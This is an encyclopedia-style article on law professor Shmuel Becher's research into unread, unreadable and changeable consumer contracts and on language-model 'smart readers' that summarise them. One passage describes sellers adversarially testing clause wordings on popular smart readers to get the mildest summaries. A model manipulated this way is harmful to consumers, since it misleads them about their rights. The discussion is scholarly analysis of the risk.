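# Shmuel (Samuel) I. Becher: career and work on consumer contracts and artificial intelligence

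## Education, academic posts and the problem of unread contracts

Shmuel I. Becher, who also publishes as Samuel I. Becher, is a professor of law at City University of Hong Kong. Most of his work concerns the fine print in consumer contracts, which businesses write, customers accept without reading, and courts usually enforce anyway. He has studied it for two decades, often with Uri Benoliel of the College of Law and Business in Ramat Gan, Israel. More recently he has written about artificial intelligence, with Yonathan Arbel on language models that read contracts for consumers and with Mark Bartholomew on software that shops for them. He and Benjamin Alarie also wrote *Superjustice*, a book about AI in legal systems.

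Becher moved to Hong Kong in 2026. Until then, according to City University of Hong Kong, he was Professor of Law at Victoria University of Wellington in New Zealand. Melbourne Law School and Universidade Católica Portuguesa, which both hosted him as a visitor, still list him at Wellington.

### Degrees and posts

Becher earned his first law degree, an LL.B., at Tel Aviv University in 2001, followed by an LL.M. (2003) and a J.S.D. (2005), the American research doctorate in law, at Yale Law School. Becher's *A "Fair Contracts" Approval Mechanism* (2009) gives these dates in its author's note and the title of his unpublished thesis, *A Fresh Approach to the Long-lasting Puzzle of Consumer Contracts*, in a footnote. Early in his career he clerked for Aharon Barak, Chief Justice of the Israeli Supreme Court, and served on the Israeli Standard Contracts Tribunal, which could approve or strike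 out terms in the contracts businesses offer to the public. City University of Hong Kong lists both roles without dates.

His first teaching post on record was in Israel, at the law school of the College of Management Academic Studies, where he was an assistant professor in 2009 and an associate professor by the time of Becher and Unger-Aviram's *The Law of Standard Form Contracts* (2010). At Wellington he joined the School of Accounting and Commercial Law, which is outside the law faculty. He was an associate professor there when the New Zealand Law Society's *University study finds online consumer contracts too complex* reported on his work with Benoliel, and later became a full professor.

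Several visiting posts overlapped with his years in Wellington. City University of Hong Kong lists the University of Bayreuth in 2022, Singapore Management University in 2023–2024 (as Lee Kong Chian Visiting Professor), Universidade Católica Portuguesa in Lisbon and Porto in 2025, and Melbourne Law School in 2025–2026. City University credits him with more than 100 publications, including policy submissions and commentary for the general public. Melbourne counts more than 50 articles and book chapters.

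Becher has also written about subjects other than contracts. He and Anne-Lise Sibony have written about product obsolescence, the constant turnover of goods that feeds mass consumerism, and he and Andelka Phillips have written about companies that sell genetic tests. In the online publication The Regulatory Review, he has argued for better health labels on the front of food packages and for government action on the risks of DNA testing.

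The same publication lists Becher as an AI and Society Fellow of the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco, but doesn't name a project or an output. The Center created the fellowship for scholars in economics, law, international relations and related fields, and set the first round for 1 June to 21 August 2026. Fellows choose their own research questions and need no previous AI research. By the end of the three months, they should have a substantive interim result that could become a journal article, a blog post or a lecture series, and they present it at a closing workshop.

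### Contracts that nobody reads

Someone signing up to a streaming service might enter her email address and card number, then click a button beside a notice in small text that continuing means accepting the terms of use. She does not open the link to the terms, which cover renewal, price changes, refunds and disputes. The company wrote them once and offers them to every subscriber, and nobody there has the authority to change a clause for her.

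This is a standard form contract, which a business drafts in advance and offers to every customer on the same terms, without negotiation. Bargaining with each subscriber would cost more than the subscription brings in, and mass markets could hardly work without standard terms, so Becher does not object to the form itself. He is concerned with how the law treats the click. Under the duty to read, people are bound by terms they accepted and had a chance to read, whether or not they read them. The link gave the subscriber that chance, so the terms bind her. Becher told the New Zealand Law Society that companies in most common law countries have no clear matching duty to write contracts that a customer could read.

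Lawyers know that almost nobody fulfils the duty to read. The *Restatement of the Law, Consumer Contracts*, a summary of how American courts decide such cases, concedes that getting to know the terms is "neither rational nor feasible" for most consumers. Courts there intervene against the worst abuses but otherwise enforce the contracts. The result is the no-reading problem, in which sellers have little reason to offer fair terms because consumers rarely read the contracts they accept. A streaming service that added a generous refund clause, for example, would bear the cost of the refunds without gaining any subscribers.

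An older economic argument held that the market could solve the problem of unread contracts. On this view, not reading is sensible, because the likely savings do not justify the time it takes, and the market can work even if only some customers compare terms and reject bad ones. The seller offers everyone the same contract and cannot tell who reads it, so if it loses enough of these customers, it will improve the terms for all. Alan Schwartz and Louis Wilde developed this argument in 1979, and a later writer put the necessary share of informed customers at a third or more. If the argument is right, the state should mostly leave the content of contracts alone and promote competition and short, plain drafting, so that more people read.

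Behavioural law and economics studies legal rules using psychological findings about how people decide, rather than assuming they decide rationally. Becher applied it to unread contracts in *Behavioral science and consumer standard form contracts* (2007), which adds further reasons for not reading. Long documents overload people, and people tend to believe that the mishaps a contract provides for will happen to somebody else. The fear of looking distrustful or difficult in front of the clerk also discourages reading.

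These biases also affect the people who do read, which is more damaging to the older account because an informed minority disciplines sellers only if it correctly weighs what it has read. A customer who studies the late-payment clause but is sure she will never pay late has no reason to choose another seller. Becher cites the example of credit cards from Oren Bar-Gill's work, in which borrowers underestimate how much they will borrow and competition does not correct the mistake.

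Becher and Esther Unger-Aviram studied how large that minority is at a time when most writers on the question relied on intuition. They gave 147 people, mostly master's students, questionnaires with everyday scenarios: renting a car at an airport, opening a bank account, leaving clothes at a laundry, and enrolling a two-year-old at a sought-after nursery school. Some questions were about signing the contract. Others described a later dispute, such as one over a lost suit or a broken air conditioner in the hired car, and asked what the respondent would do first.

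| Scenario | Would read the whole contract before signing | Would read it as a first response to a dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Car rental | 19% | 43% |
| Bank account | 8% | 55% |
| Laundry | 25% | 73% |
| Nursery school | 76% | 63% |

Becher and Unger-Aviram concluded that the findings do not support the existence of a substantial reading minority. This slightly overstates the results. The share of readers was significantly below one third for the car and bank contracts, but for the laundry contract the gap could have been due to chance, and for the nursery school contract a large majority were readers. People seem to read when a child's welfare is at stake, which suggests that "nobody reads" describes some kinds of contract better than it describes consumers in general.

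However, people probably read contracts less often than the table suggests. The respondents were predicting their own conduct in an imagined situation, and it is easy to say on a questionnaire that one would read the bank's terms. If so, the case against the informed minority is stronger than the significance tests suggest, and the nursery school result is the least reliable.

The right-hand column matters because many people read the contract only once something has gone wrong. Reading it then can still help, because a seller worried about its reputation may waive a harsh clause when a customer complains. But the seller will tend to do so for customers who push, so those who read the clause, believe it and give up will bear the loss. Becher and Unger-Aviram describe this as discrimination after the fact, since all customers get the same unfair contract but only the assertive ones escape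 its terms.

In a second questionnaire, respondents said what would make them read a contract before signing. The cost of the transaction, the length of the contract and the chance of changing its terms mattered most, while legal jargon, dense print and small type mattered little. A streaming service that rewrote its terms in simple words and large type might therefore gain few readers at sign-up, particularly if the terms stayed long and non-negotiable. Plain drafting might help more when a subscriber returns to the contract during a dispute.

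### Letting someone else do the reading

One remedy for unread contracts is to have somebody else read them on consumers' behalf before they reach consumers. Israel tried this in 1964, when it became the first country to pass a law specifically on the content of standard form contracts, according to *Three Modes of Regulating Price Terms in Standard-Form Contracts*, a report for a 2018 conference on comparative law. The *Standard Contracts Law* (1982) replaced that law and established the Tribunal on which Becher served.

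As enacted, the 1982 law gave the Tribunal up to twelve members with three-year terms. District court judges served as president and deputy president, and at least two of the other members had to represent consumer organisations. Three members normally heard each case.

A contract could come before the Tribunal in two ways. A business could submit its own form for approval, with the Attorney General or a representative as respondent. If the Tribunal found no "unduly disadvantageous" condition, its approval lasted for up to five years, during which customers could not challenge the contract in court on that ground. The Attorney General, the consumer protection commissioner or a consumer organisation could also ask the Tribunal to annul a term, and it could strike the term out or change it as far as fairness required. The statute listed terms that were presumed unfair. One was a clause that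 let the supplier decide to raise the price after the contract was made, unless the cause lay outside its control. A streaming service's right to increase its monthly fee at will, for example, would have been presumed unfair. The Tribunal could not review the price itself.

The scheme disappointed despite offering five years' protection from lawsuits. In 2009 Becher called its success "highly disputed" and its activity considerably limited, citing figures that another scholar, Galia Messika, had collected. He also noticed that most businesses that won approval did not print this on their contracts. Perhaps they did not expect it to attract customers. Israel in practice abolished the advance-review mechanism in 2014, according to the conference report.

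In his 2009 article, Becher tried to rescue the idea for the United States. He proposed an independent certifier, the Fair Contracts Approval Organization, which would review a seller's form and award a mark of quality, much as the Good Housekeeping Institute does for household products. Certified contracts would have some immunity from legal claims. Sellers could also seek approval for only part of a contract if the unapproved terms appeared together in a conspicuous box, possibly in red, so that consumers would know which terms to focus on.

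Partial approval is the weak point because, as Becher recognized, one clause can undo all the others. He cites Fleet Bank, which issued a credit card with "no annual fee" and about six months later imposed a $35 fee under a clause that allowed it to change the contract. An American appeals court ruled that the bank could not charge any annual fee for the first year. A seller could have ninety-nine harmless clauses certified, display the mark, and leave a clause like Fleet's in the box for uncertified clauses. Consumers would then be safe only if they read the box. That is a much smaller task than reading the contract, but the mark may well persuade them that they do not need to do it.

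By 2021 Becher was arguing, with Adar, that public agencies should oversee consumer contracts before the terms do harm, as a supplement to the courts. In *Ending the License to Exploit*, they criticise the assumption behind most existing protection, that wronged consumers will notice and challenge exploitative terms and that alert courts will then deal with them. They also doubt that concern for reputation restrains firms. They summarised their proposal in *Administrative Control and Consumer Exploitation in Standard Form Contracts* (2021), published in The Regulatory Review. They argue that people exaggerate how hard it would be to enforce.

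The Israeli record is a test of that reply. The voluntary design may explain part of the failure, because approval depended on businesses applying for it, and a regulator that chose its own targets would not have to wait for them. But public officials and consumer groups could also challenge a term before the Tribunal without the seller's cooperation, and its activity still remained limited, so weak incentives for sellers cannot be the whole explanation. Money, staff or political will may also have been short, and a new agency could face the same shortages.

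In *The Puzzle of Effective Consumer Protection Legislation*, Becher (2020) warns that consumer laws can hurt the people they are meant to help. He recommends moving gradually, relying on empirical evidence, passing temporary laws, and giving more responsibility to agencies and consumer organisations. Agency oversight fits the last recommendation well, but on the evidence so far it would be safest to try it under a temporary law.

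## Research on unreadable, hidden and changing contract terms

In his 2007 article, Becher looked for psychological reasons why consumers don't read contracts. One of them, the fear of looking distrustful in front of a clerk, hardly applies online, yet people rarely read the terms there either. In a series of studies beginning in 2019, Becher and Benoliel collected the contracts of popular websites and examined how firms write them and what powers firms reserve for themselves.

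### Scoring 500 contracts

Their first study dealt with sign-in-wrap contracts, online contracts that users accept by registering or signing in, with the terms behind a link. Two older forms are clickwrap, where the user sees the terms and clicks "I agree", and browsewrap, where merely using the site is supposed to count as acceptance. American courts routinely enforce sign-in-wrap contracts but often refuse to enforce browsewrap contracts against consumers.

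In a 2012 case, a man sued Facebook in New York, claiming that it had deactivated his account because he was Muslim. Facebook's terms required all claims to be brought in Santa Clara County, California. He denied having read the terms, but the court held that they still bound him and transferred the case there. It did not consider whether the terms were readable, because no general rule required Facebook to write readable terms.

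Benoliel and Becher (2019), in *The Duty to Read the Unreadable*, tested whether people could read sign-in-wrap contracts if they tried. In September 2018 they went down a ranking of the most popular websites in the United States until they had 500 that used these contracts, reaching number 988. The sites included search engines, shops, news outlets and video games, and averaged about ten million American visitors a month. Earlier researchers had scored 264 software licences and the terms of 329 social media sites, and found both hard to read.

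Benoliel and Becher ran each contract through two formulas built into Microsoft Word. Each gives a readability score, a number computed from sentence length and word length that estimates how hard a text is to read:

Flesch Reading Ease = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

Flesch-Kincaid grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

Reading Ease runs from 0 to 100, and a higher score means an easier text. The Flesch-Kincaid score is an American school grade or, above 12, the total years of education a reader needs. Following common advice on consumer materials, Benoliel and Becher treated a text as unreadable if it scored below 60 on Reading Ease or above 8 on Flesch-Kincaid. Oregon also requires a Reading Ease score of at least 60 for the instructions on its income tax forms.

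On each test, 498 of the 500 contracts failed. The mean Reading Ease score was 34.9, which is typical of academic journal articles, and the mean grade level was 14.7. In 70.4% of the contracts, the average sentence was longer than 25 words, the upper limit in many writing guides. One sentence in a video game company's terms was 161 words long. Benoliel and Becher suspect that contracts on less popular sites are even less readable, because those on sites with fewer page views scored slightly lower. But the correlation was only 0.15, and every site in the sample was among the thousand most popular.

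An invented clause for the streaming service shows how the formulas work:

> The Company may change the subscription fee at any time without prior notice. If you continue to use the service after a change, you accept the new fee.

The clause is one sentence of 30 words and 51 syllables, or 1.7 syllables per word. Its Reading Ease is therefore 206.835 − 30.45 − 143.82, or 32.6, and its grade level is 11.7 + 20.06 − 15.59, or 16.2. That makes it a fairly typical specimen. A plainer version might be:

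> We may change your subscription fee at any time without telling you first. If you keep using the service, you accept the new fee.

| | Original | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Words per sentence | 30 | 12 |
| Syllables per word | 1.70 | 1.33 |
| Flesch Reading Ease | 32.6 | 81.9 |
| Flesch-Kincaid grade | 16.2 | 4.8 |

The rewritten clause passes both tests easily, but the company can still raise the fee whenever it likes. The formulas also measure only length, so reversing the words in each sentence would not change the scores. Benoliel and Becher saw that firms could exploit this, for example by writing short sentences that lack a subject or a verb. They would therefore treat the scores as a minimum requirement and prohibit serious grammatical flaws.

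### What should follow from an unreadable contract

Benoliel and Becher argue that the duty to read requires consumers to do something that firms have made nearly impossible. They propose a matching duty on firms to write readable contracts. A firm whose contract failed either of two readability tests would be in breach, and its customers would no longer have a duty to read. Courts could also replace an unreadable term with one that strongly favours the consumer. Until firms have this duty, judges could decide that nobody truly agrees to an unreadable contract. The New Jersey Supreme Court reasoned this way in January 2019, when it found that a home warranty customer had not assented and referred to the unreadability of the arbitration clause.

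People might ignore readable contracts too, but Benoliel and Becher reply that nobody can know this until firms write some. They add that readable contracts would help customers who consult them in a dispute and consumer organisations that want to compare terms. However, they also cite an experiment by Omri Ben-Shahar and Adam Chilton, in which simpler privacy disclosures did not change the behaviour of people who were focused on another task, as most people are when they sign up for a website. The argument from fairness is stronger, because it is wrong to hold people to a task they cannot perform, even if few of them would have tried.

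Readable contracts could even harm consumers. Benoliel and Becher cite a warning by contracts scholar Tess Wilkinson-Ryan that judges may see one-sided terms as more legitimate when those terms are easy to read. If so, the rewritten clause might leave the streaming subscriber worse off than the original, because she would face the same fee increase with less chance of escaping it in court.

Few people at the time seem to have doubted that consumer contracts were hard to read. A reviewer in Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, called the findings "hardly revelatory" but thought such studies put pressure on lawmakers to revise the duty to read.

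### The case against readability scores

Five years later, Arbel (2024), whom Benoliel and Becher had thanked for comments on their draft, challenged that belief in *The Readability of Contracts*. Arbel analysed 2 million contracts from several decades and many industries. The median readability scores of consumer agreements were almost the same as those of daily news articles. Readability tools could differ by up to 4.6 grades on the same text. Arbel also found no support for the common claim that Americans cannot read past an eighth-grade level, and called it a myth.

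In *Consumer Contracts are Fairly Readable, Suprisingly Sloppy, and Sometimes Irrelevant*, David Hoffman concludes that readability scores are mostly junk. He writes that consumer contracts are long but about as readable as magazine articles. Hoffman discloses that he commented on Arbel's drafts.

The two studies may conflict less than they seem to, because they make different comparisons. Benoliel and Becher measured website contracts against a fixed threshold and a published range for academic journals. Arbel compared contracts with other kinds of writing, using, according to Hoffman, a composite of the existing measures. Website contracts could score about 35 while much ordinary journalism also scores below 60. In that case the threshold is too strict, since millions of people follow the news without trouble. The terms of popular websites may also be harder to read than the average consumer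 contract in Arbel's much broader collection.

The eighth-grade threshold is the weakest part of the 2019 study. To show that most American adults read at that level, Benoliel and Becher cite articles on nutrition, asthma education and orthopaedic implants, which are unlikely sources for a measurement of national literacy. The Flesch-Kincaid formula came from tests of Navy technical personnel on Navy technical passages, and they were reading in rather different conditions from someone choosing a video subscription.

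The gap of 4.6 grades would also make the proposed duty hard to enforce. One program might put a contract at grade 8 and another above grade 12, and firms would choose the first. Microsoft Word ignores phrases ending in a semicolon in a vertical list, so Benoliel and Becher replaced the semicolons with full stops in 50 documents. The average grade stayed at about 14.6. This test addresses only that quirk of Word, and Arbel's criticism is much wider.

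In their 2019 article, Benoliel and Becher acknowledge that readability is only part of the problem, because a contract with perfect scores can still be too long or depend on technical legal terms. They also suggest requiring firms to ensure that a large share of their customers can understand the key terms. A firm could measure this directly by asking a sample of subscribers whether the fee can go up. Given Arbel's findings, this looks like a better basis for a legal duty than a readability score. Benoliel and Becher also mention early attempts to have AI read legal texts, an idea that Becher and Arbel later developed as the smart reader.

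In *Consumer Contracts Have Many Problems, but “Readability” May Not Be One*, Bayern (2024) quotes Arbel's complaint that the effort spent on simpler wording could have gone to competition, targeted disclosure and enforcement against unfair practices. By then, most of Becher's work with Benoliel was about topics other than wording.

### Terms that change or disappear

The invented fee clause is an example of what Becher and Benoliel (2021) studied in *Sneak in Contracts*. A sneak-in contract gives the firm broad power to change the consumer's rights and duties after she accepts, on its own and without telling her. The firm might raise a fee, revise its privacy policy or change how the parties settle disputes. Becher and Benoliel examined 500 sign-in-wrap contracts of popular American websites and found that the vast majority were sneak-in contracts.

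According to Hila Keren's 2020 Jotwell review of the article, 479 of the 500 contracts had a change-of-terms clause, and 472 explicitly let the firm change the terms on its own. Only 5% to 6% of the firms with such a clause promised to tell consumers that a change had occurred, and none promised to tell them what had changed. A firm that promised no notice may still email its customers, so consumers probably hear about more changes than these promises would require.

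American contract law normally makes it hard to change a deal. The classical rule required each side to give something new. The modern rule relaxes this requirement if new circumstances justify the change and the result is fair. A change-of-terms clause avoids these limits because the customer has supposedly agreed to the changes in advance.

Becher and Benoliel prefer "a subtle approach" that would make changes more transparent. They think requiring consent to each change would cost too much and that firms would pass the cost on to consumers. Keren finds their approach too weak. Firms have used amendment clauses to add class action waivers, and a customer who can no longer join a class action gains little from notice of the next change. Keren also describes a court that accepted a firm's general right to amend its contract but refused to enforce a mandatory individual arbitration clause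 that the firm had added later.

Keren is surely right about terms that govern disputes, since people rarely think about suing until they need to. Notice may be enough for a higher monthly fee, because the subscriber can cancel. A law could require consent for changes to dispute terms and clear notice of other changes, which would avoid much of the cost that worries Becher and Benoliel.

*Hidden Contracts* (Becher and Benoliel, 2023) defines a hidden contract as one that a firm has changed and then removed from public view, although it still binds consumers. Suppose the streaming service's January terms promise refunds for outages, and the company replaces them in June. A subscriber with a claim about a March outage needs the January terms but can no longer find them. Becher and Benoliel report that leading firms with billions of online customers routinely use hidden contracts, and they propose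 a legal duty of transparency. A firm could probably meet much of this duty by keeping dated copies of its old terms online, at almost no cost.

Benoliel and Becher's *Termination Without Explanation Contracts* (2022) is about contracts that a firm can end without giving a reason. Hoffman's *Defeating the Empire of Forms* cites the paper for Amazon's terms on returns. As the Facebook case shows, a customer who suspects that a company closed his account because of his religion will struggle to prove it if the company does not have to give a reason.

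### Messy contracts and dark contracts

In *Messy Contracts*, Benoliel and Becher (2024) define a messy contract as one without a table of contents and informative headings. They examined the sign-in-wrap contracts of the 100 most popular websites and found that firms routinely write messy ones. A subscriber looking for the refund clause in such a contract must search the whole document. They argue that messiness also makes terms harder to understand and remember, and burdens the courts and watchdog groups that have to navigate the contract.

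This measure avoids some of the problems with readability scores. Two people can usually agree on whether a contract has a table of contents, and a heading such as "Price changes" helps readers at any grade level. Headings matter most to people who already have a question, who are also the people most likely to open the contract.

In *Dark Contracts*, Becher and Benoliel group these practices under the concept of a dark contract, a consumer contract that lacks transparency in its language, in how the firm can change or end it, or in how it handles disputes. A single streaming contract could be unreadable, messy and open to secret changes. Becher and Benoliel argue that these problems do more harm together than separately, because consumers become afraid to assert their rights and regulators cannot see how firms use their power. They also think obscurity gives firms "moral wiggle room", which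 makes it easier for people in the firm to behave badly.

Becher and Benoliel write about firms designing these tools, but Hoffman doubts that so much design is involved. Hoffman discusses David Horton's study of 582 contracts that require consumers or workers to take disputes to arbitration. Many of the clauses were badly drafted. Some required payment of fees without identifying who had to pay, and others specified a governing law that was worse for the firm. Horton blames the complexity of arbitration law, while Hoffman suspects that firms often copy terms from elsewhere without much thought.

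Hoffman also cites a study of employment contracts in Washington State, which banned non-compete clauses for workers earning less than $100,000. If employers valued the clauses, some should have raised salaries slightly to reach that threshold, but the researchers found almost no sign of this. Employers may still have hoped that a clause they never meant to enforce would scare workers into staying. Becher and Benoliel attribute a similar effect to dark contracts, so the finding is not clear evidence against their argument.

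The figures on change-of-terms clauses also don't show whether firms set out to exploit their customers. Nearly every firm would have such a clause if each had planned to do so, or if their lawyers had all copied the same template. Subscribers pay the higher fee either way, but the difference matters more for regulation, because a firm that copied a clause without thinking may give it up easily, while one that profits from it will look for a way around any new rule.

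### Remedies that can be withdrawn

Becher's studies with Benoliel strengthen the case he made with Yehuda Adar for public agencies to review contracts before the terms do harm. A consumer cannot challenge a change she never heard about, and she will have trouble enforcing a contract that is no longer available. An agency could demand the old versions and compare clauses across a whole industry. Hoffman has doubts about readability, but he would go further than Becher. In *Defeating the Empire of Forms*, he proposes a state law that would make low-stakes written form contracts with consumers and employees unenforceable.

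Becher has been wary of sweeping laws. In *Unintended Consequences and the Design of Consumer Protection Legislation* (2018), Becher advised making consumer laws gradual and temporary, because many groups with different motives influence legislation and some of the evidence behind it will turn out to be wrong within a few years.

The readability duty that Becher and Benoliel proposed in 2019 fits this advice badly. It would cover consumer contracts in general, rely on fixed scores and let courts impose punitive terms on firms that failed to meet them. Arbel counts nearly 800 plain-language laws across the United States, and if Arbel is right, the movement behind them relied on a false belief about how well Americans read. Expiry dates on these laws would have forced legislatures to re-examine the evidence.

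Requiring firms to keep old terms available would be a safer first step. It doesn't depend on a theory of how people read, and a regulator could check compliance in minutes. If firms found a way around the requirement or nobody used the old terms, the legislature could let the law lapse.

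## Language models that read contracts for consumers

After his 2019 article on unreadable contracts, Becher worked with Yonathan Arbel, a law professor at the University of Alabama who had commented on that article, on a paper about machines that could read contracts. Their draft of *Contracts in the Age of Smart Readers* is dated 1 December 2020, six months after OpenAI released GPT-3, the language model they relied on, and almost two years before ChatGPT came out. The George Washington Law Review published the paper in 2022.

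Becher had mostly asked what the law should do about consumers who do not read contracts. He and Arbel now asked what would change if reading them took almost no effort. They use the term "smart reader" for a tool, built on a language model, that simplifies, explains or ranks contracts for a consumer. In an essay for The Regulatory Review, *Contracts and Privacy Policies in the Age of Smart Readers* (2022), they suggested that such tools might solve the no-reading problem "without any government intervention". The suggestion is surprising because Becher and Adar had argued in 2021 that public agencies should police contract terms. Becher and Arbel gave the practical reason that no regulatory solution was close to general acceptance, despite years of proposals for bans, labels, rankings and agency oversight.

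### Four capabilities

Arbel and Becher write that a smart reader can simplify legal language, personalise the presentation to the user, interpret terms, and benchmark contracts against one another.

Their essay shows the first of these with a clause headed "Controlling Law and Severability" from a tablet's licence agreement. The clause chooses California law, excludes a United Nations convention on the sale of goods, makes an exception for British consumers, and sets out what happens if a court refuses to enforce part of the licence. The model reduced this to two sentences: California law applies, but people who live in the United Kingdom are covered by the law of their own country.

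The buyer then wants to know what "severability" means, and the model explains that if a court finds part of the licence unenforceable, the rest still applies. It could personalise the explanation, giving a curious teenager one version and a sophisticated adult another. The smart reader also benchmarks a privacy policy by scoring it, showing the average score for the industry, and pointing to competitors with better terms. A streaming subscriber might learn that a rival service promises a month's notice before it raises its fee.

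The tablet example also shows how much can depend on the user's questions. The first answer left out severability, and the buyer asked about it only because the word was in the heading. In what Benoliel and Becher call a messy contract, with no informative headings, nothing would have prompted her to ask. Leaving out the convention on the sale of goods will matter to few tablet buyers, but a similar omission could hide a clause that costs them money.

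A different difficulty with benchmarking is that someone must decide how much each term counts. If one subscriber cares about refunds and another about the sale of her viewing history, a single score for the whole contract may suit neither.

### From cheaper reading to better terms

One economic argument for smart readers is that more people should find out what they are agreeing to if a free tool can explain a contract in a few minutes. The Regulatory Review essay acknowledges that consumers may not use the tools even when they are free. Becher's survey with Unger-Aviram gives some reason to doubt that they will, since respondents cared about their chance of changing a contract's terms as well as its length. A smart reader shortens the text but doesn't make the streaming company more willing to negotiate. Benchmarking partly makes up for this, because a subscriber who can't change a contract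 may still be able to choose another.

The success or failure of smart readers will also help to test theories of why people don't read contracts, according to a machine-generated summary of the 2022 article on Arbel's website. If people ignore a contract summary that is free, short and clear, the time and effort of reading cannot have been the main obstacle.

Arbel and Becher think that smart readers could produce "term competition", in which sellers compete over the contents of their contracts, even if only some consumers use these tools. This is the informed-minority argument, which Becher had criticized for more than a decade, partly because people who do read contracts still misjudge the risks. A smart reader could help by putting a neglected risk, such as a weak warranty, at the top of its summary. It might also tell a borrower who is sure she will never pay late how often other borrowers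 do. She may well believe she is different, so smart readers answer only part of the objection.

Competition also requires sellers to offer different terms. Nearly all the website contracts that Becher and Benoliel examined let the firm change the terms unilaterally, so ranking them on that point would give a consumer very little to choose between. A firm could drop this clause and advertise the change, but the customers who might choose it for that reason would come only as smart readers became more common.

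### How the argument could fail

The informed-minority argument depends on sellers being unable to tell who reads their contracts, and smart readers could change that. Stacy-Ann Elvy, who reviewed the article for Jotwell in November 2022, reports Arbel and Becher's warning that businesses could offer better terms to people they expect to use smart readers and worse terms to everyone else. For example, a streaming service that could detect the tool in a visitor's browser might show her a fair contract and other visitors a harsh one, so her use of the tool would no longer protect them. Becher and Unger-Aviram found the same kind of discrimination in disputes, but here it would occur at the time of sale.

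The risk that firms will give visitors different contracts weakens the economic case most, because it would stop the mechanism from working, while the other risks would make it less effective. According to the summary on Arbel's site, Arbel and Becher propose using the laws against unfair and deceptive practices as a remedy, but a regulator would first have to notice that two visitors had received different contracts.

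Models also make mistakes. Arbel and Becher distinguish isolated errors from correlated ones and would judge both against the error rates of human readers. That standard is fair, since hardly anyone asks a lawyer to review a streaming contract. Correlated errors are more worrying because, while a lawyer who misreads a clause misleads one client, a popular model that drops an exception could mislead millions of people in the same way. The law currently gives them little recourse against the maker of the tool or the seller.

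Sellers may cause some mistakes deliberately. In an adversarial attack, someone words an input so that a model handles it wrongly, which Arbel and Becher describe as "exploiting the statistical nature of machine learning models". The streaming service could try twenty versions of its fee clause on the most popular smart readers and publish the one that produced the mildest summary. Nobody outside the company would see the other versions, and the published clause would still be accurate, so a subscriber would struggle to show that the company had deceived her. Arbel and Becher describe the legal system as ill-equipped to detect or deter such manipulation.

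### What courts should do with the duty to read

Judges and legislators justify much of consumer protection on the ground that people do not read contracts. Elvy reports that Arbel and Becher think this may be a technological problem that smart readers can help solve, rather than an ethical one that calls for legal intervention. In their view, smart readers may soon make the no-reading justification obsolete, though others, including other kinds of market failure, would remain.

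They are more cautious in their advice to courts, warning that judges and policymakers may become less vigilant too early. They want policymakers to resist expanding the duty to read before the technology is ready. A court would be strongly tempted to expand it, because if a link beside a sign-in button counts as a chance to read the contract, a free app that explains the contract in plain English looks like a much better chance. A judge could easily conclude that a subscriber who did not use the app is responsible for not knowing the terms.

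Smart readers could also give firms an argument against Becher and Benoliel's proposed duty to write readable contracts, namely that customers have software to interpret them. Accepting that argument would shift the work of making a contract intelligible from the firm to the customer, who would also bear the risk that the software gets it wrong. The tools' accuracy and number of users would be a sounder basis for changing the law than their existence.

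Elvy calls the article a noteworthy contribution and is persuaded that smart readers, if widely adopted, could improve consumers' understanding and make them more aware of alternatives. Elvy also relays the concern that a tool may oversimplify a term and leave the consumer understanding less, a risk that later testing confirmed. Elvy and Nancy Kim later edited the handbook in which Arbel and Becher's follow-up study appeared.

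### The 2023 test

The 2022 article used selected examples, which can show that a model can explain a clause but not how often it succeeds. Others were starting to measure the success rate. In *Predicting Consumer Contracts*, Noam Kolt tested GPT-3 on a new set of questions about terms of service. Kolt noted that nobody had yet explored in detail how well such models could inform consumers of their rights.

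Arbel and Becher (2023) ran their own test of language models. Their paper, *How Smart Are Smart Readers?* (2025), appeared as a handbook chapter in February 2025, when the models it tested were about two years old. Most of the detail about the method comes from a machine-generated summary on Arbel's website (2024), which refers readers to the paper for the authoritative text.

According to that summary, the contracts came from large consumer companies, including Netflix and Google. Arbel and Becher chose cheap but competent models, among them versions of Claude and ChatGPT. They revised their prompt several times, eventually instructing the models to use simpler and shorter language, lose no information, and keep necessary legal concepts. These demands are hard to meet together, since cutting most of a text's words usually removes some content. Many contracts were also too long for the models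 of the time, so Arbel and Becher built their own smart reader, which handled the text in chunks.

Two abstracts of the study give different figures for how much shorter the contracts became. The version dated 25 June 2023 gives a 66.9% cut in length and a saving of 14 minutes 41 seconds in reading time. An undated post by Public Citizen reproduces an abstract that gives a 49% cut and no figure for time. The figures in the machine-generated summary are close to those in the June 2023 version, with contracts falling to about 30% of their original length and average reading time dropping from 20 minutes 45 seconds to 6 minutes 6 seconds.

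Both abstracts also report that smart readers turned college-level texts into texts that a fifth-grader could read. That appears to describe only the best model. According to the summary on Arbel's site, Claude-001 lowered the Flesch-Kincaid level by 5.6 grades, to 5.4, which implies a starting point of about grade 11. The average improvement across the models was 1.47 grades, which would lower a contract from grade 11 to about grade 9.5. Some models made the contracts more complex even when prompted to simplify them, so the benefit to a consumer in 2023 depended heavily on which tool they used.

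The models did better on vocabulary, reducing the number of difficult words (those not on a standard list of familiar words) by 61% on average. But all these measures share the weakness of the scores in the 2019 study, because a short, simple summary can still be wrong.

Arbel and Becher picked out 11 "traps" for unwary consumers in Spotify's terms and looked for them in simplified versions by ChatGPT-Turbo and Claude. Both versions covered most of the traps but left out different ones. Arbel and Becher inferred that two models might complement each other, and that language models might systematically miss certain kinds of information. They thought the flaws caused by splitting the text into chunks were temporary. The assessment was subjective and covered a single contract, and Arbel and Becher had chosen the traps themselves, so it is better evidence of the kinds of omission that occur than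 of how common they are.

They then had GPT-4, the most capable model in the study, simplify individual clauses that matter to consumers.

| Clause | Change in the text | Problem in the simplified version |
|---|---|---|
| Wall Street Journal, changes to the agreement | Down to eighth-grade level, 26% fewer words | Could suggest that changes need no communication to the customer |
| Wall Street Journal, arbitration | From PhD level to eighth grade | Left out the right to complain to state or federal agencies |
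| Airbnb, data from third parties | From college level to sixth or seventh grade, 50% fewer words | Left out the sharing of friend lists and could mislead about consent to background checks |
| Amazon, risk of loss | Modest gain in readability | Did not make clear that the buyer bears the loss if delivery fails |
| Spotify, limits on liability | Better scores, slightly longer text | Replaced legal terms with inexact phrases that changed the meaning |

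The Amazon clause is easy to read but can easily be misunderstood. In the simplified version, the goods "are yours once we give them to the carrier". Legally, this means that if the parcel disappears on the way, the customer has lost her own property, not Amazon's, though she will probably read the sentence as good news.

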